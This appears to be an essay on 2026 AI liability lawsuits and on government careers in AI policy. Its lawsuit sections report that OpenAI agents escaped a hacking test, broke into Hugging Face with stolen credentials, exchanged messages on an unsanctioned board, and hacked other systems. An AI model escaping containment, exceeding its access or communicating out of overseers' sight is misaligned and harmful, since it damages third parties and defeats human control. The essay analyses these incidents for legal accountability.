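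More ambitious bills have made little progress. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for harm their models caused to non-users, if a human who did the same thing would have been liable. Neither bill became law in 2025.

Other legislators want to protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would shield a developer from suits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with its product, if it publishes how the model works and what its limits are. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would go further and protect a frontier developer from liability even for mass deaths, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or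 recklessly. The bill would replace developers' incentive to take care with an incentive to publish, which would be a change for the worse if the reports can be as vague as SB 53 allows.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two of the main lawsuits of 2026 are about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a hacking test. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers partly by using stolen credentials, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

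OpenAI and two outside groups published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

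A court would find this much simpler than the pathogen case. OpenAI built the agents, removed their safeguards and ran them, so no terrorist or careless customer was involved. But the losses were small for a company of OpenAI's size, and an order to compensate Hugging Face would barely affect it. Weil designed his punitive damages proposal for this sort of near miss.

### California's case against OpenAI

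California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had got out. By its own account, OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

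The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance instead of negligence. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Attorney General can use it without proving that anyone lost money. A public nuisance is an interference with a right that the whole community shares. California cities and counties used this theory to win a case against paint companies over lead, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in 2021 in a suit against an opioid maker. Bonta would have to persuade a judge that unsafe testing threatens everyone who depends on a computer, even though the intrusion hit only a few organisations.

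The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, they could be thousands of times higher. In a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted individual communications and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million.

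An injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, would do more for safety than the fines. A judge could require better isolation and monitoring and then supervise the company for years. A lawsuit also helps the state get information. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted messages, but in a lawsuit a judge can order the company to hand over internal records and its staff to testify under oath. This could reveal far more about loss of control than California's incident reporting law has.

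OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is partly true, since Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems, but it is a weak legal defence because a company can't usually excuse a dangerous practice by showing that its competitors do the same. OpenAI also points to its published reports and stronger safeguards, which might persuade a judge that an injunction is no longer necessary.

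### The other cases of 2026

None of the main suits has reached trial.

| Filed | Who is suing whom | Allegation | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida against OpenAI and Altman | ChatGPT endangers the public | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance |
| September | Antitrust plaintiffs against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google | The companies illegally agreed to slow AI development | Antitrust law |
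| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) against OpenAI | OpenAI knowingly, or through wilful blindness, caused the Hugging Face break-in | Unfair competition, unauthorised access to computers |
| October | At least eight states against OpenAI | ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults about its safety | Mainly deception |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | Developing the most advanced models is unlawful | Unfair competition |
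| November 16 | California against OpenAI | OpenAI tested dangerous models unsafely and misled the public | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

Florida is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September it also asked for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Florida's suit, like those of the eight other states, is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users. In a separate Canadian case over a school shooting, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. These cases have little to do with the worst catastrophes, but they may decide whether a chatbot is a product and how far a developer must anticipate its users' crimes, which are questions a court would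 also face after an AI-assisted attack.

LASST, a public interest law group, sued over the break-in seven weeks before California did. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, wants the law to trace harm caused by an agent back to a responsible human or company, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A private group can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. LASST argues that it had to divert staff time and resources to the incident, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

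The four nonprofits go much further, asking a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their complaint cites agents that tried to hack a university library and that got past a paywall to Georgia's vote counts (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They argue that developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves are unlawful business practices (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No statute forbids either, and a state judge will be very reluctant to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to halt. An order against specific testing practices is much more likely.

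The nonprofits also quote executives' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. Such statements are good evidence that the companies foresaw the danger, but using them in court gives companies' lawyers a reason to discourage them. The same applies to internal risk assessments, since a company that never writes down a danger is harder to sue over it, unless the law also requires the assessment.

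Lawsuits can also penalize developers for being cautious. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim a coordinated slowdown may have harmed paying subscribers. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and it has no clear exception for safety. Even a weak case might make companies nervous about agreeing to pause together. Congress could remove this obstacle with a narrow exemption for government-approved safety agreements.

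Federal and state officials are also investigating but have not sued. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in the summer into whether AI companies had broken consumer protection law, and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act against a company that exaggerates its safety measures even if nobody gets hurt. Fifteen states had jointly asked OpenAI to be more open about the break-in in August, according to City & State PA (2026).

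### How much courts can do

Liability scores unusually well on adoption because the main rules already exist. A few lawyers can start a case that might change how a whole industry tests its products, and opponents can't stop them by lobbying a committee chair. Finishing a case takes longer. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in 2023. An AI developer might release dozens of models in that time. A court can grant a temporary injunction within weeks, but the plaintiff must persuade the judge before most of the evidence is available.

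Companies that expect to lose in court may take more care long before a judgment. The evidence for this in AI is thin. OpenAI strengthened its test environments after the break-in, but it was also facing bad publicity and possible federal rules, and most of the suits came later. The effect is probably strongest for harms that are easy to trace, such as damage by a company's own agents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses healthcare to illustrate how hard it is to attribute harm when an AI system is part of a human decision. Biological misuse would usually involve such a decision, made by someone committing a crime.

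Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have described tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil thinks it should be the centrepiece. He has a good case for accidents that a large developer could pay for, since a company that bears the full cost of its accidents needs less regulation. But if a disaster causes damage worth twenty times as much as the company, liability without the punitive damages he proposes provides only a twentieth of the right incentive, and no legislature has come close to adopting them. Preventing disasters of that size requires rules that apply before the harm occurs.

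Campaigners would therefore probably achieve more by opposing small clauses that could weaken existing liability laws than by seeking new ones. The FRONTIER Act would already protect licensed verifiers from most claims over a catastrophe. A similar clause protecting developers could be a concession needed to reach a federal deal, and it would remove an incentive that currently costs the government almost nothing.

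## Government careers as a way to influence AI policy

Several AI rules depend on details that a few officials have yet to settle. If the annual defence bill becomes law, Commerce Department staff will have about nine months to propose how exporters must track their chips. In California, the Department of Technology is due to recommend whether the legislature should change SB 53's definitions. People who want to influence such decisions can campaign from outside government or seek the government jobs that involve making them.

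*AI policy in the US government*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, is the main statement of the case for working inside government. It is mostly for Americans, since most federal posts require citizenship.

### Why work in government

The US government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the chip supply chain. Researchers and campaigners can propose a rule, but it takes effect only if a legislator or regulator adopts it. 80,000 Hours thinks people who can carry out good ideas are often scarcer than the ideas themselves. Carrying them out means getting the details right, negotiating between agencies and drafting language that holds up.

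The chance to act may also be brief. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *The US AI policy landscape*. In 2026, the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and agencies had 60 days to design a testing scheme. Federal hiring often takes months, so an expert who applied at the start of either period would probably have been hired after it ended.

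Politicians cover too many subjects to master them all, so they rely on staff they trust. Few of those staff know much about AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation, reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government.

Public demand for action doesn't make up for this shortage. In one recent poll, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. 80,000 Hours compares this with the 2010s, when voters broadly supported federal action on opioids and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. Those laws mainly addressed prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. An AI law could fail similarly if, for instance, it counted only the computing used to train a model when attackers gain more from running it longer.

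The opioid example supports only part of the career advice, because skill in government helps most when it comes with good judgement about which danger matters. By 2016, synthetic opioids were already killing more Americans than prescription painkillers, and a well-informed adviser could have pointed this out. But an official who carried out the prescription rules perfectly would have prevented few fentanyl deaths.

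### Posts, pay and time to influence

The posts differ most in how long they take to lead to any influence. The table follows 80,000 Hours, except for the fellowship terms.

| Post | Levers within reach | How people get in | Time to influence | Pay and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a member of Congress | Bills and amendments | Few formal requirements, but almost always a choice of party | As little as 2–3 years from intern to an influential role | Low pay at first. The job depends on the member keeping the seat |
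| Congressional committee staff | Federal AI law, chip controls, agency budgets | Often after working for a member | Short once hired | Better pay for senior staff. Influence falls when the party loses its majority |
| Career staff at BIS or CAISI | Export controls, chip tracking, model tests | Slow hiring, often with a security clearance | Long from a junior post, shorter for an established expert | Staff normally stay when the president changes |
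| Political appointee | Any federal lever | Ties to the president's party, usually with years of experience | Almost immediate | Ends with the administration or sooner |
| State legislature or agency | Transparency laws and their enforcement | Less competition than in Washington | Often short | Some jobs last only for a legislative session |
| Fellowship | Depends on the host office | Relevant expertise, often an advanced degree | Months | Usually one or two years |

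In 2022 the House of Representatives set a minimum salary of $45,000 for its staff, which is low for the cost of living in Washington. Senior agency jobs pay much more. In 2026, for example, the White House budget office advertised a job leading a federal AI policy team with a salary of $169,279.

80,000 Hours generally advises against a junior civil service job as a first step, because promotion is slow. It prefers work on congressional committees and says people underrate the appropriations committees, which control agencies' budgets. Those committees could decide whether CAISI can afford more testers or BIS can afford more inspectors, without Congress passing an AI law.

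Fellowships offer a faster way into government for people with technical knowledge. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains AI and biotechnology experts and pays them to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The training is remote and part-time, and lasts ten weeks. Fellows earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, according to a Rutgers University listing. TechCongress, a similar programme, places equal numbers of fellows in Democratic and Republican offices.

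Timing can affect how much influence a government post offers. In 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a fellowship at the California Department of Technology for a mid-career AI expert, paying $90,000–$110,000 and running from May 2026 to June 2027. The fellow would contribute to reports for the legislature and advise on frontier AI safety. The department's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by January 1, 2027, during the fellowship. The fellow might therefore be able to suggest requiring companies to report stolen model weights before anyone gets hurt, though legislators would still have to agree.

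Entry rules will keep some people out of government jobs. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana, generally rules out a security clearance, and a past donation to one party can prevent someone from getting a political post under the other. Europeans might do better at the EU AI Office, which is short of staff.

### What individual staff have changed

Ryan Nesselrodt, a physicist, spent a year as a fellow in the office of Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat. He helped write an amendment to the defence bill on the risks of integrating AI with nuclear weapons systems, which led the Defense Department to report to Congress, according to APS News' *Applying physics to national security on Capitol Hill* (2026). The American Physical Society publishes APS News and sponsored the fellowship, so it had reason to present the year as a success. Although the result was a report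 rather than a limit on what the military may do, it is still a lot for a newcomer to achieve in a year.

Dean Ball had more influence in less time. He joined the White House from a think tank in April 2025, was the main staff author of that July's AI Action Plan, and left in August. The plan called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. An adviser can get a useful measure like this into a presidential plan in four months, but others have to carry it out, and by mid-2026 the government had still not made the screening compulsory.

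An official can sometimes change what a rule does just by interpreting it. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which showed companies how his office interprets the law.

A staffer's contribution is often impossible to determine. For example, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and introduced the GAIN AI Act, the chip bill that negotiators dropped in 2025. Banks's office did not answer when a reporter asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

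Most mid-level and senior federal employees interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) could describe a time they had a large positive effect, such as saving hundreds of millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories. The interviewees also said they had more often done good by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a useful one. Blocked policies leave little public record, so the known cases may understate what insiders achieve.

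There is better evidence that fellows stay in policy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice that repeats Horizon's own figure, says more than 90% of Horizon's alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge had earlier found that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy, but thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and nobody has compared Horizon's fellows with similar applicants it rejected. The figures also don't measure whether fellows changed any rules.

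At least two fellows worked directly on export controls. The Washington Examiner reports that one supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that the other, a data scientist, worked at BIS studying whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that gaining influence through a government career may take too long. In its older article, 80,000 Hours guessed that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, and thought that the median person in AI policy would have little impact. If officials make the decisive choices about AI within three years, most people who start in junior roles now will still be in junior roles at that point.

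80,000 Hours argues in its November 2025 guide that people overestimate how long they need to become useful more often than they underestimate it. It suggests fellowships, congressional jobs and short master's degrees instead of a PhD, which can take six years or more. But it makes an exception for anyone confident that AI matching human abilities is fairly likely by 2027. A forecast of the same length made today would extend to about the end of 2028, which leaves time for little more than a fellowship.

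Party politics can undo years of work. Congressional staff almost always have to choose a party and rarely switch later. When the Democrats take over committees in January 2027, a Republican staffer who spent 2026 learning how to write an AI law will lose much of their influence. Career officials formally have more job security, but federal employment fell by more than 200,000 in 2025, partly through dismissals.

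Several of these problems have occurred together at CAISI. Collin Burns, whom the administration chose to run it, left in April 2026 after less than a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). An expert who joined in January to publish independent tests would have had a very different job by then.

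Junior staff control even less of what they work on. Nesselrodt also covered energy, infrastructure and shipbuilding, and once met every water agency in California in one day. Congressional staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. 80,000 Hours warns that the long hours, low job security and constant turnover make burnout unusually likely.

The worst outcome of a government career in AI policy is doing harm. A well-meaning official could tie AI safety to one political camp, which would make it easier for the other to dismiss. They could also give the public false comfort. If a government tester's results stay secret, the company may tell customers that the government has examined its model even though the tester thinks it is dangerous. Or an official might block a technology that would have done a great deal of good. Such mistakes last longer in government than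 in a think tank, because reversing a policy is much harder than correcting a paper.

These objections apply less to a one- or two-year placement than to spending many years working up through the civil service, because a placement takes little time and lets an expert find out whether the work suits them.

### Who pays the fellows

A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Many of the foundation's grants go to work on catastrophic risk from AI, and 80,000 Hours has received much of its money from the foundation.

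Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement "a conflict of interest" because fellows may work on laws in which their funders have a stake. Other critics argue that the fellows draw attention away from bias, privacy and lost jobs and towards apocalyptic risks, according to Feedbagel's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a summary of a critical news story. At the time, each of the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

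The critics disagree about whose interests the fellows serve. Stretton describes them as the AI industry's staffers, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. But the export controls that some fellows worked on reduced Nvidia's sales.

Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for their views, and that the host office decides what each fellow does. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

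This answer deals with the charge that funders give fellows orders, but only partly with the worry about influence. An office that has one person who understands AI will tend to see the subject as that person does, whoever assigns the work. The argument for these careers depends on fellows having this influence, and if they do have it, the public has a fair interest in who pays them. Congress could ease the problem by hiring more technical staff with its own money. Until then, full disclosure of fellows' funding and a wider range of funders would help.

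### Working from outside

Think tanks let people study one subject for years and, unlike most federal employers, often hire foreigners. Their influence is hard to predict. Andrew Selee, formerly of the Wilson Center, said that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged by whether they get policy implemented. But sometimes their influence is large. In October 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that its analyses had informed new export controls and a major White House action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Think tanks also supply new administrations with staff, so a job in one can lead to a job in government.

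Advocacy groups try to persuade officials directly. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was one of the few that openly asked Congress for strict laws against catastrophic risk, until it ran out of money in 2025. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* (2025), an account by a former staff member, lists more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and three cases of an office accepting CAIP's edits to a draft bill. One edit gave a safety office wider powers. That is about 135 meetings for each accepted edit, and an edit matters only if the bill passes. About one federal bill in fifty does. The meetings may also have had effects that can't be counted.

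CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in several 2025 posts that the field spends far too little on advocacy. He counted at least three researchers on American AI governance for every advocate, and estimated that an ordinary congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. He wrote that good ideas don't spread by themselves, so a movement with excellent research and no advocates achieves nothing. His former colleague's best guess is that advocacy gets about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

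*AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Michael Dickens's review of 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, also found that advocacy focused on getting policies implemented is neglected. Dickens had helped CAIP in its last months, so the review is not entirely independent support.

Funders have replied that advocacy can do lasting damage by making AI safety a partisan issue or locking in a bad law, whereas failed research usually just wastes money. They also worry that a clumsy group takes up time that staffers would have given to a better one. CAIP's defenders answer that AI was going to become political anyway, and that a law can include an expiry date. People who know the funders blamed CAIP's own mistakes more than hostility to advocacy. It hired too quickly, and two founding members left early. Other groups, such as ARI, have received large grants.

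Green-Lowe's ratio shows that advocates are scarce. He allowed for the advocacy that researchers do themselves, which brought the ratio only slightly below three to one. But the ratio doesn't show how much each person achieves, or that another advocate would change a vote, and RAND's research seems to have reached the officials who were writing export controls. Still, much of what CAIP wanted, including independent auditors and emergency powers, appeared in the FRONTIER Act about a year after CAIP closed. The incidents of 2026 probably explain this better than CAIP's meetings do. But by then CAIP could no longer use the relationships it had built, which is a reason for donors to keep a competent group going through quiet years.

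Elections decide who hires congressional staff. Campaign work is also a common route to those jobs, because winning candidates hire people they already know. CAIP endorsed two candidates who promised to make AI safety a priority. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies with pointed questions about their security promises, in language that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. A campaign worker takes a bigger risk than an agency official, since a narrow defeat may leave little to show for a year's work.

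AI companies offer the most direct access to frontier models. 80,000 Hours once recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over an equally senior one in Washington, partly because it expected people to move easily from such companies into government. Burns's week at CAISI suggests that people can no longer count on this. An employee can improve a company's tests before any law requires it, but will find it hard to argue publicly that the company should slow down. Independent evaluators such as METR now offer some of the same access without the loyalty to a company, but they have few jobs.

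### A staffer's choice in numbers

The choice between inside and outside work depends partly on which step of a policy a person can improve. Suppose a measure has a 40% chance of adoption and, once adopted, a 50% chance of working, in which case it removes 2% of catastrophic risk. All these figures are invented. The expected reduction is

0.40 × 0.50 × 2% = 0.40%

A campaigner who raises a policy's chance of adoption by half a percentage point reduces risk by 0.005 × 0.50 × 2%, or 0.005 percentage points. An official who raises the chance that the policy works if adopted by two percentage points reduces risk by 0.40 × 0.02 × 2%, or 0.016 percentage points, about three times as much.

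The official comes out ahead only because we assume they can move their number four times as far as the campaigner can. Per point of change, the campaigner does slightly better, at 0.010 against 0.008. The assumption is plausible for a well-known bill, because thousands of people try to influence whether it passes and perhaps a dozen write the regulations afterwards. It would not hold for an obscure amendment that nobody opposes.

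The calculation also leaves out who would otherwise have had the job. If the next-best candidate would have raised the chance of success by 1.5 points, the official's contribution is only half a point, worth 0.004, which is less than the campaigner's. Campaigners are replaceable too, but perhaps less so in a field with few paid posts. The official could also do harm. If there is a one-in-four chance that the official's work lowers the chance of success by two points instead of raising it, the expected gain falls by half, to 0.008.

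Officials can add more expected value by joining an agency after a measure has passed. Raising the measure's chance of working by two percentage points is then worth 0.04 percentage points of risk reduction, because the 40% chance of passing no longer discounts it. A specialist can therefore watch which bills pass and then apply to the agency that will carry them out, if it hires quickly enough. Someone who improves the text before the vote may do as well. A staffer whose amendment raises the share of risk removed from 2% to 2.2% also adds 0.04 percentage points.

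The result depends on the person's career stage. The last column shows how much the same person, working outside government, would have to raise the odds of adoption to do as much good.

| | Chance of a useful post in time | Rise in chance of working | Expected risk reduction (percentage points) | Equivalent rise in adoption odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 10% | 2 points | 0.0016 | 0.16 points |
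| Mid-career engineer | 50% | 2 points | 0.008 | 0.8 points |
| Senior official already in post | 100% | 5 points | 0.04 | 4 points |

The graduate's estimate depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. A congressional office that promotes quickly might raise it to 30%, which would bring the expected reduction to 0.0048, nearly the same as the experienced campaigner's. A graduate's first job in advocacy would probably achieve much less than the campaigner's work, so the better choice is whichever job would teach them more in two years.

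Engineers have the strongest reason to move into government, if the post uses their skills. Few people can tell whether a chip's location check would give a regulator a false reading or whether a test environment isolates a model. A fellowship lets engineers try the work and return to industry if the host office assigns them work that doesn't use their skills.

A senior official rarely has an alternative worth as much as a four-point increase in a policy's odds of adoption. The harder decision is whether to stay under leaders they disagree with. If the official would raise the policy's chance of working by five points and their successor would lower it by five, staying is worth 0.08, twice the figure in the table. But an official can use that reasoning to justify staying in a post where they no longer have any influence, and their presence may then reassure the public about a policy that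 isn't working.
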